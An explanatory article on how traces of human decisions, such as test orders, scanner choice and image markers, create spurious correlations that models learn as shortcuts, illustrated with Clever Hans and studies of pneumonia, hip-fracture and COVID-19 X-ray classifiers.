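# Spurious Correlations That Come from Hidden Human Decisions in Machine-Learning Data

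## What does it mean for a model to learn a human decision instead of the task?

Machine learning fits a computer program, called a model, to recorded examples so that it can make predictions about new ones, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia or whether one sentence contradicts another. People produce nearly all of those records. They choose which patients to scan, which tests to order, what to photograph and how to word a question, and these choices are often correlated with the answer the model has to predict. A model can then score well by learning to detect the choices while learning little about the disease or the sentences, but this stops working when people start to choose differently. Machine-learning researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in which psychologists found the same problem more than a century ago.

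Clever Hans was a Berlin horse whose owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him in the early 1900s as able to add, read, spell and keep track of the calendar. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf correctly found no trickery; von Osten believed in his horse's abilities. Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, then ran a comparison the commission had not, giving Hans the same kinds of problem with a questioner who knew the answer and with nobody present who knew it. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials when no human could see the number card, and in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the experimenters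 repeated each sum after learning the result, he got 29 of 31 right.

Pfungst then looked for how Hans was getting the answers. With large blinders on, Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not. The cue was the questioner's posture. Hans began to tap when the questioner bent forward slightly to watch his hoof, and stopped when the questioner's head involuntarily jerked up a little at the right count. Pfungst found that Hans could still answer correctly when the questioner's back was turned, which contradicts some later accounts that he read faces. Pfungst could also produce wrong answers at will. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

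The horse's answers were informative because a person who knew the sum stood in view. Knowing the sum affected how the person moved their head, and the horse responded to that movement with its hoof, so it didn't need to add. A model can likewise rely on a person's judgment, using data instead of a head movement. For example, a doctor who suspects a disease orders a test, the order goes into the patient's record, and the model predicts the disease from the order. This cue is harder to catch than von Osten's because the doctor need not be present when the model makes its prediction. And because the doctor often only suspects the disease, whereas the questioner knew the sum, the model learns the doctor's mistakes along with the doctor's skill.

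### The terms

A model's features are its inputs, such as the pixels of an image, the entries in a record or the words of a text. The label is the recorded answer that the model has to predict. Developers usually split labelled cases at random into a training set for fitting the model and a test set held back to check it. For yes-or-no labels, a common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

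Suppose clinic staff write a note on the X-ray films of patients they are worried about, and the note appears on 80% of films that show a disease and 10% of those that do not. A model that uses only the note, and nothing about the lungs, would still reach a respectable AUROC of 0.85. In 72% of random pairs of one diseased and one healthy film (0.8 × 0.9), only the diseased film has a note, so the model ranks the pair correctly. In another 26% the two films tie, and ties count as half, which adds 0.13. If the staff stop writing notes, the AUROC falls to 0.5.

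The note is a trace of a human decision, which is a feature that is in the data because of what a person chose, suspected or did. The look of the lungs is the task signal, the information the model was meant to use. The link between the note and the disease is a spurious correlation, and a model that depends on it has learned a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) defines spurious correlations and shortcuts formally. Some subset of the input features is relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the label and any feature outside that subset is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Which features are relevant therefore depends on the task somebody intended. If the task were to guess a bird's type from its habitat, the water behind a duck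 would be the relevant feature and its feet the spurious one.

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier definition, which requires that the spurious attribute not predict the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. They are surely right about traces of human decisions. If the clinic's staff had written a note on every diseased film and no others, the notes would predict disease perfectly there but be useless at a clinic where nobody writes them.

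A confounder is a factor that influences both a feature and the outcome, and so links them although neither causes the other. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) retell the case of a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. The hospital was the confounder, because it accounted for both the token and the mix of patients. The classifier did surprisingly badly at hospitals it had not been trained on because of a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learns from and the data it is used on.

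### Why a random test set cannot expose a shortcut

If the clinic's developers set aside a random half of their films for testing, the notes will still be on about 80% of the diseased films and 10% of the healthy ones, so the model will again score about 0.85. A larger test set would only measure this misleading score more precisely. Hans's exhibitions had the same flaw, because the sums were new each time but the questioner still knew the answers.

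In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify them by at least three rules, based on shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. A test set drawn at random from the same data keeps all three patterns, so a score on it can't show which rule the network learned. The network had learned position, and it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes.

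Random splitting was designed to catch a different fault, and does: overfitting, in which a model has in effect memorised its training cases and fails on any others. But developers routinely read a good test score as evidence that the model has learned the task. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists evaluation on random splits among the causes of the problem, because it preserves the same biases in the training and test data.

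Models trained on real datasets can also learn a human decision instead of the task. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older statistical technique. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses. The researchers then computed which pixels each classifier relied on. The neural network used the horse and its rider, while the older model used the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Cutting the tag out greatly lowered the older model's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the model's classification from "car" to "horse".

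A high average accuracy can also hide a failure on part of the test set. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, imitated the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic by merging 2,597 older chest X-rays, all without COVID, with 535 from a newer collection of mixed origin. They classified the X-rays using PubMedCLIP, a model that other researchers had already trained on a very large set of medical images. Accuracy on the test set, balanced between the two classes, was 88.6%. When they separated the results by source, they found that the classifier got every older X-ray right but labeled 40% of the COVID-free X-rays in the newer collection as COVID. PubMedCLIP had been treating COVID X-rays as similar because of text-like annotations on them. The researchers could separate the results because they knew where each X-ray came from, but a hospital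 that bought such a classifier might know only its overall accuracy.

### Where people enter the data

Human decisions get in at five points, and a single dataset may contain traces from several.

- People choose whom to record and how. A hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, and the look of a portable film comes to predict illness.
- People act on a case before anyone knows its outcome. Doctors treat pneumonia patients with asthma so promptly that asthma looks protective in the records, and a model that warns of sepsis can draw on the antibiotics a doctor has already ordered.
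- People assign the label. A network that learns from past hiring decisions predicts whom recruiters would pick, which in a case that Geirhos and colleagues mention meant favouring men.
- People write the examples. A worker who has to turn a true sentence into a false one often just adds "not", and the word becomes a sign of falsehood.
- People rate answers. If raters prefer long answers, a chatbot trained on their ratings learns to write at length.

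Some of these traces are more informative than others. A doctor's order is informative about the patient, often more so than anything else in the record available to the model. The worker's "not" reflects a writing habit and wouldn't help anyone understand sentences from another source. Labels are a harder problem, because when the recorded answer is itself somebody's decision, a model that copies the decision perfectly will get a perfect score on every test that uses it as the correct answer.

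### Cows, cameras and tanks

Many spurious correlations do not come from human decisions. In the standard example, cows mostly stand on grass, so a network can learn to detect grass instead of cows. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

Steinmann and colleagues sort spurious correlations by whether they already exist in the world (the cow's grass) or arise from sampling (a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds). Human traces appear in both groups. The tags on the horse pictures came from sampling, but the asthma pattern would persist even in a perfect sample of every hospital record in a country, because doctors' habits are part of the world the records describe. A more useful test for the present subject is whether the correlation would disappear if people changed their practice while the animals and diseases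 stayed the same. The asthma pattern would disappear, but the link between cows and grass would mostly remain.

Image datasets partly reflect the decisions of the people who took the pictures. Photographers decide which cows to photograph, how much meadow to leave in the frame, and which shots to upload. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) found one large collection heavily skewed towards outdoor scenes and people interacting, and traced this to its single source, the photo-sharing site Flickr, where users tend to post landscapes and social occasions. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) uses the term capture bias for the effects of positioning, lighting, background and camera settings, and notes that people pose when they know they are on camera. *SNAP* (2025) examined the data that cameras store with each picture, including their settings, across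 thirteen widely used image collections and found significant capture bias.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used pictures from twenty camera traps, which are unattended cameras that monitor wild animals. Models trained on pictures from some of the sites recognised animals poorly at others. No photographer framed the shots, but a person did decide where to fix each camera, so it would be hard to say how much of the failure came from that decision and how much from the landscape itself.

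In the best-known story about a network that learned the wrong thing, the error also comes from when somebody took the photographs. In the usual version, the US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers train it on photographs of woods with and without tanks, and it classifies all the photographs they held back correctly. When the Pentagon tries it on new pictures, it does no better than chance. Somebody had photographed all the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

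This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the story and found no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the country, whose tanks they were and which pictures were sunny. In some, the network fails on the held-back photographs, which would be ordinary overfitting and teach a different lesson. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that, some fifty years earlier, after a talk on tank detection at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had suggested that the network was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone ever showed he was right. The talk may well have been about work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published in 1964. Their paper reports no such failure, and a related project report from 1962 describes a processing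 step that removes overall brightness from the images.

The essay also argues that the legend exaggerates the danger. Modern image networks learn from huge collections by many photographers, where a shortcut that works for one category will seldom work for a thousand, and developers deliberately vary the brightness and cropping of training pictures. The essay cites a 2011 comparison by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros in which a car detector scored 57% on its own dataset and 36% on another, a real loss but far from a collapse. Geirhos and colleagues are less optimistic and hold that systematic biases persist even in very large datasets. The essay's argument is strongest for photographs from the open web, where thousands of strangers' habits partly cancel out, and much weaker for the records of one hospital, where the same staff follow the same routines for years.

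## Why can training not tell a human trace from the task signal?

Standard training does not discourage a model from using a hospital's routines to predict the labels in its records, because it selects the rule with the lowest average error, whether that rule describes a disease or a doctor's habit. Even if training worked perfectly, records that staff collect under one set of habits would not show which correlations depend on those habits, however many records there were.

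### The rule with the fewest errors

Most models learn by what researchers call empirical risk minimisation. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, define it as a search for the rule h with the smallest average penalty over the n training examples:

(1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x₁ stands for the features of the first example, y₁ for its label, and ℓ for the penalty on a bad prediction. The formula has no term for why a feature goes with a label. Steinmann and colleagues make the same point about a model that sorts waterbirds from landbirds, which gets pictures and labels but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird.

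In a hypothetical clinic, half the patients have a disease. A tissue feature in the patients' scans agrees with the label in 85% of cases, and a doctor's mark on the scan agrees with it in 95%. The feature's errors are independent of the mark's, both among diseased patients and among healthy ones.

The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often the feature agrees with the label. It adds the weight when the feature points to disease and subtracts it when the feature points to health. The tissue's weight is ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73, and the mark's is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. If both point to disease, the total is about 4.7, which means a 99% chance of disease. If only the mark does, the total is 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21, or a 77% chance. So the best classifier follows the mark whenever the two disagree, and the tissue affects only the predicted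 probability.

This classifier is right 95% of the time on the training data, but only 50% of the time at a clinic where the marks have nothing to do with the disease. A classifier that used only the tissue would be right 85% of the time at both clinics, but training does not select it because it would make three times as many errors on the training data. More scans from the first clinic would not help, because the mark predicts the disease better than the tissue does there.

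All of the classifier's errors fall on the 5% of cases where the mark is wrong. To catch this, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst. Here it is 0%, although overall accuracy is 95%.

A trace can predict the label better than the task signal does because people often know things that the model's inputs do not contain. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give the example of surgical ink around skin lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that is not in the photograph, in which case the most accurate classifier for those photographs has to use the ink. That classifier would fail in ordinary use, where it is supposed to help with the judgement before anyone has drawn a mark.

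### Simplicity bias

The clinic calculation applies only to traces that predict better than the task signal. Networks also rely on features that predict worse if they are easier to extract, a tendency called simplicity bias. This bias is usually helpful, and many researchers credit it with making huge networks generalise instead of memorising their training data.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity bias on artificial data. They defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone. In one dataset, a single cut through the simple feature gave the right label 95% of the time. Each complex feature gave the right label every time, but its values fell into seven alternating bands, so a network had to learn several cuts. Networks trained without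 the simple feature learned the bands and scored 100%, while those trained with it scored about 95%. When the researchers shuffled the simple feature among the test examples, accuracy fell to 50%, which showed that the networks had not used the complex features at all. An extensive search over training settings did not change this.

The same happened with pictures that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks classified the pairs perfectly using the digit alone, and swapping the vehicles made no difference to their output. One of the four designs could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when it could not rely on the digit.

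Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, gave a network an easy feature and a hard one that was right 90% of the time. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature was right only 80% of the time. They also showed that a developer can partly predict these preferences before training. When two visual features predicted the label equally well, networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. This ranking matched how easily a simple classifier could read each feature from an untrained network.

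Even an ideal classifier should often give some weight to an easy feature if it helps predict the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore computed the statistically optimal classifier for their artificial data and counted only the reliance beyond that as excess. They separated predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Linear models showed almost no excess reliance, networks with one hidden layer of nonlinear units showed some, and deeper networks showed more. In pictures where the colours of a circle and a square both carried information about the label, the network relied more on the larger shape, even when it was the less reliable one.

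They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 exactly when a₁μ₁ is greater than a₂μ₂. Here a is the scale of a feature in the input, and μ is the distance of each class's average from the midpoint between them, which is larger for more predictive features. By this rule, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time outweighs a task feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut's scale is about 1.24 times the task feature's. Near that point, the theorem gives only the direction of the bias, not its size. The experiments that compared network depths at those two accuracies used a scale ratio of 64.

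Traces of human decisions are often easy for a model to pick up. People draw marks on scans so that other people will notice them, and a test order is a single entry in a record, whereas the disease may show only in a combination of many measurements. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features in general tend to be simple, which seems plausible for most of the traces in medical data. But Steinmann and colleagues note that networks sometimes learn a shortcut that is no easier than the intended solution.

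Simplicity bias can also be temporary. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. The label was the product of one set of entries, and the spurious feature, which usually matched the label, was the product of a smaller, separate set. The networks took longer to learn the true rule when the spurious feature was simpler. Stronger correlation between the feature and the label also slowed them, but it had little effect until it passed a threshold, after which the delay grew sharply. Even when the feature matched the label 99% of the time, the networks eventually learned the true rule perfectly, though they did not unlearn the spurious feature.

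These networks most likely recovered, when those of Shah and colleagues did not, because they could not rely on memorisation. Qiu and colleagues supplied fresh examples throughout, so the only way to get the exceptions right was to learn the rule. Shah and colleagues used a fixed training set, on which their networks scored between 98% and 99.9% while staying at about 95% on new examples. Their networks seem to have memorised most of the exceptions, which left little error to drive further learning. Steinmann and colleagues describe the same tendency in models with very many adjustable numbers. A hospital's dataset is also fixed, and in the invented clinic even endless fresh scans would not help, because the tissue feature is wrong 15% of the time.

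### Features a network encodes but underuses

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the task signal. The early layers of a classifier turn the input into features, and the last layer weights those features to produce an answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied the two parts separately. They used Waterbirds, a dataset that other researchers made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training pictures.

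| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test pictures | Worst-group accuracy, plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it did very badly on them. Once the researchers removed the backgrounds, it recognised birds about as well as the network with balanced training. It had encoded the birds but gave the background too much weight. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) also supports this. A training method that protects the worst-performing group improved results mostly by weighting the features better, not by learning better ones.

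This is encouraging, since reweighting features is far easier than learning new ones, but it does not always hold. Hermann and Lampinen could reliably read the hard feature out of their networks only when the networks were using it. With the stacked digits and vehicles, Kirichenko and colleagues could no longer recover the vehicle with high accuracy when the digit predicted the label perfectly in training.

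Training also depends on how noisy the task signal is. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) showed mathematically, for a simple linear network, that training produces good task features only if they are less noisy than the spurious ones. The best share of the weight for the task feature is s² / (c² + s²), where c² and s² are the variances of the noise in the task and spurious features' links to the label. On Waterbirds, the bird always matches the label and the background fails to match it 5% of the time, so conditions are favourable. In the invented clinic, the tissue fails to match the label 15% of the time and the mark 5%, so conditions are unfavourable. In the paper's image experiments under such conditions, training left a network with worse features than it had started with.

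Medical data often resemble the clinic example more than Waterbirds, because a scan is not always enough to make the diagnosis. This may partly explain why *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found, in tests on medical data, that models remained susceptible to spurious correlations after last-layer retraining.

### Do larger, pretrained models suffer less?

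Developers now rarely train a network from scratch. They start with a model already trained on a large general collection of data (pretraining) and adapt it to their task. Pretraining can change which features are easy to learn. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) compared two copies of a small image network on pictures of dogs and cats with an added shortcut. The copy trained from scratch relied on the shortcut, while the copy pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, relied more on the animals. But ImageNet contains dogs and cats, so the pretrained copy could already recognise them. A network that has to find early signs of kidney failure in one hospital's records would probably not have that advantage.

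Pretraining did not remove the problem in other tests. Hermann and colleagues found that ImageNet-pretrained networks also relied on Waterbirds backgrounds, and PubMedCLIP, the model behind the mistaken COVID labels, was also pretrained. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about pictures on 124 kinds of spurious correlation, and even the best models often relied on them. Extra training on synthetic examples helped the models with kinds of correlation they had not seen, but somewhat lowered their overall performance. Newer models may well do better.

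D'Amour and colleagues compared an ordinary image network with a larger one pretrained on far more images. On photographs showing objects in unusual settings and positions, the larger model scored 52% and the ordinary one 26%. Scale therefore helps with unfamiliar pictures. It helps less when a human trace predicts the label better than anything else in the data, because adapting a model to one hospital still means minimising average error on that hospital's records.

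### Two hospitals with the same records

Suppose researchers solved all of this and had a method that extracted every statistical pattern from a dataset without favouring the easy ones. It still could not tell them what a correlation would do once people changed their behaviour. Here are the invented records of 1,000 patients:

| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ordered | 80 | 90 | 170 |
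| Test not ordered | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the patients who had the test, 47% died (80 of 170). Of the others, 2.4% died (20 of 830). Two different hospitals could have produced these numbers. In the first, the test is a harmless blood test that doctors order when a patient looks gravely ill. The patient's condition is a confounder because it leads to both the order and the death. In the second, the test itself kills patients, and staff order it regardless of how ill the patient is.

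Suppose each hospital starts testing everybody. At the first, the blood test doesn't affect the patients, so 10% still die. At the second, every patient now runs the risk of the procedure, and 47% die. A model fitted to the table predicts a 47% risk for everyone at both hospitals, which is correct at the second but nearly five times the actual rate at the first.

Before the change, the model's predictions were equally good at both. A hospital that only wants to forecast deaths while its doctors keep practicing as before doesn't need to know which explanation is true. The difficulty starts when people act differently, and hospitals usually install a model to change how people act.

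A million patients would not help, because both hospitals would still produce the same proportions. Any doctor could say whether a blood test kills people, but that knowledge comes from outside the records. Without it, we can't tell what would happen if everyone had the test. The 80 deaths among the 170 tested patients would still happen, but the records don't show what the test would do to the other 830. Anywhere from none to all of them might die, so the overall death rate could be anywhere from 8% to 91%.

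Recording more about each patient can help. If the records held everything that influenced the doctors' orders, researchers could compare tested and untested patients who were alike in those respects, and any remaining difference in deaths would be due to the test. But the doctor's impression of the patient, which may be the main reason for the order, often goes unrecorded. The hospital could instead order the test at random for a while. Researchers can also compare several environments, which are settings where people collect data under different practices.

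### Models that differ only in use

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways a model with a good test score can fail in use. In a structural failure, the most accurate rule for the training data is the wrong one. The clinic with the marked scans is an example, and every well-trained model from that clinic should fail in the same way. In underspecification, many rules do equally well on the test set, only some of them are sound, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets.

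A standard model of epidemics shows how different parameter values can fit the same data. Early in an outbreak, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Only this difference can be estimated from early case counts. Values of β = 0.3 a day with D = 10 days, and β = 0.7 a day with D = 2 days, both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the early data identically. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak with the first pair, and under 5% with the second. A fitting program would return one pair or the other depending on where its search began.

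Networks have millions of adjustable numbers, which makes far more such ties possible. There was one in the network that learned the position of stars and moons instead of their shape, since both rules fit its training pictures perfectly. To look for ties in realistic systems, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly, changing little more than the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines settings such as a network's starting values. They then compared the copies on ordinary test data and on stress tests, which present deliberately altered or unusual cases.

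One of these systems, trained on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose the injury from a blood test. Most patients have that test in the morning as part of a routine panel, while patients the staff are worried about have extra tests at other hours. The time of a test and the other tests ordered with it are therefore largely traces of what doctors suspected, although kidney function also varies somewhat over the day.

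The researchers trained 15 versions, five random seeds for each of three network designs. On ordinary test data, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point measure of how well a model picks out rare cases. When the researchers shifted the times in the test records and deleted the blood tests that were not needed for the diagnosis, the scores fell and spread further apart. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions about different patients, and one was far more sensitive to the alterations than the other. A hospital choosing between them on their ordinary test scores could not have detected this difference.

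Language models gave similar results. The researchers pretrained five copies of BERT, a widely used model of the time, and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They checked whether the copies rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between this gender gap and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies. The correlation had little to do with a copy's accuracy, so a model did not need the stereotype to do the task well.

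The distinction affects what a developer can do. At the invented clinic, a model that ignores the mark loses ten points of accuracy on the clinic's own data, so a developer who looks only at the test score will keep using the mark. When the problem is underspecification, dropping the trace may not lower accuracy at all. In what they call a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the kidney model without any record of the time of day, and it did just as well on the ordinary test data.

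## How do choices about whom to scan, where and with what machine become predictors?

D'Amour and colleagues could delete the time of day from the kidney records because it was a separate entry. The ward and the machine can't be deleted from an X-ray this way because they affect the pixels. A network can therefore use them even though nobody listed them as inputs.

When a patient with suspected pneumonia is too unstable to travel to the radiology department, staff bring a portable X-ray machine to the bed. The machine's manufacturer and image processing affect how the film looks, the machine may print its own text in a corner, and the technician adds a metal token to mark left or right. Although these features have nothing to do with the lungs, pneumonia is more common among films that have them, because staff use bedside machines for their sickest patients. A model trained on the films therefore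 gives the features some weight. If the hospital assigned machines at random, the films would still look different, but the difference would not predict pneumonia.

Most of the best-known evidence dates from 2018 to 2020 and comes from old networks. The experiments are still worth knowing in detail because they measured how much of a model's score came from such marks.

### Pneumonia films from three hospital systems

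*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that could recognise hospitals. The study's 158,323 chest X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

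Much of that gap probably came from human decisions. Most of the Mount Sinai films were bedside scans of inpatients, while all the Indiana films were of outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai films also counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned possible pneumonia, a looser standard than the other two sources used.

A network trained on films from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from the two sites. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. The combined score could be higher than either separate score because AUROC compares pairs of films, one with pneumonia and one without. In roughly three-quarters of the combined pairs, the film with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from the NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. A model that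 ranked films only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, scored 0.861.

In Indiana the network scored 0.815, well below its test score of 0.931 but above the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks trained on the NIH or Mount Sinai data alone. Pooling the hospitals therefore made the test score misleading but does not seem to have made the network worse. The Indiana set had only 39 films with pneumonia, too few to rank the three networks with any confidence.

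Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on those two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
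| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The study's strongest evidence is that as the rates became more unequal, the network scored higher on its own hospitals and lower in Indiana. With equal rates, it did about as well in both.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. The metal tokens helped, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suspected that the network was detecting subtle differences in how each hospital took, processed and compressed its images.

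Training at a single hospital does not avoid the problem either. Another network, trained to tell which department Mount Sinai's portable films came from, correctly classified all 5,805 ward films and all 449 emergency films. The researchers found out why only when they looked through the films. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, and the hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm films with black and white reversed and with distinctive text.

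That perfect score is for recognising the department, not pneumonia. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, but so few portable films came from the emergency department that knowing the department would give an AUROC of only about 0.51 for pneumonia. A hospital that used one scanner for intensive care and another for outpatients would offer a much more useful shortcut.

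### Hip fractures in matched patients

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) measured how far a model at one health system depended on such traces. The study used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. From the image alone, its models identified the scanner with an AUROC of 1.00 and the scanner's manufacturer with 0.98. They predicted whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUROC of 0.79, slightly better than they detected fractures (0.78).

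The researchers also predicted fractures without any image, using only facts about how staff handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and the order's priority. These predictions scored 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the score.

To find out what the image model was using, they changed its test set. They kept all 207 fracture films and paired each with one film without a fracture, chosen at random at first and then from increasingly similar patients.

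| How they chose the films without a fracture | AUROC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, department, order priority and other hospital details | 0.52 |

In the last row, the scanner and the department no longer predicted which patients had fractures, and the model did no better than chance. Matching on age and sex alone, as some earlier studies had done, would not have revealed any problem.

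The perfect score was for predicting the scanner from the image, but later writers have sometimes misreported this result. *ShortKit-ML* (2026), which presents software for detecting shortcuts, cites it as a case of scanner identity predicting fractures perfectly.

The model was also unusually likely to fail in this way. Badgeley and colleagues took a network pretrained on everyday photographs, left most of it unchanged and reduced its output to ten numbers per film. The scanner predicted eight of those ten numbers better than anything else they had recorded. They had only 572 fracture films to train on, and they had shrunk every film to 299 pixels across, which may have erased the cracks in the bones.

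They ran a similar matching test on a hip-fracture model built in Australia by William Gale and colleagues. The model scored 0.99 on both the random and the fully matched films. Gale's team had first trained a network to find the hip joint and crop the film around it, then examined the joint at 1,024 pixels across. They had about twice as many training films, a fracture rate of 12% and more carefully checked labels. The matching was less strict because the Australian data recorded fewer details about each patient. Even so, a model that scores 0.99 after matching must be getting most of its information from the bone. A model need not rely on traces of a hospital's routines when the signal for its task is clear enough and the network can detect it.

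Even a modest dependence on traces can mislead a radiologist who uses the model as a second opinion. If a patient has had a fall, the radiologist already suspects a fracture. A high score from the model looks like new evidence, but it may partly reflect the same fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. This combination scored 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss was small, but radiologists cannot tell how much of any particular score reflects information they already had.

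### COVID-19 films from separate sources

In 2020, developers who wanted to detect COVID-19 in X-rays had few positive films and used whatever they could find. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduces the extreme version of the problem that resulted. Its 408 positive films came from a public collection that other researchers had assembled from journal figures and websites, while its negative films came from an NIH collection of 112,120. Every systematic difference between the two collections, including the style of the lettering, therefore predicted COVID perfectly.

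Networks trained on this mixture did well on held-back films from the same collections, but lost half their predictive performance on films from Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish films, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative films both came from the Valencia region. Those networks also did badly on outside data. The negative films came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two sets dated from different periods.

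To see what the networks were using, the team swapped the left-right markers between a film with COVID and one without. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID on the negative film by about a million and divided them by about 280 on the positive one. Moving the shoulders in a negative film up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, raised the odds about 700-fold. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. These figures come from single films, so they show how strongly a marker can affect the output but not how often it does.

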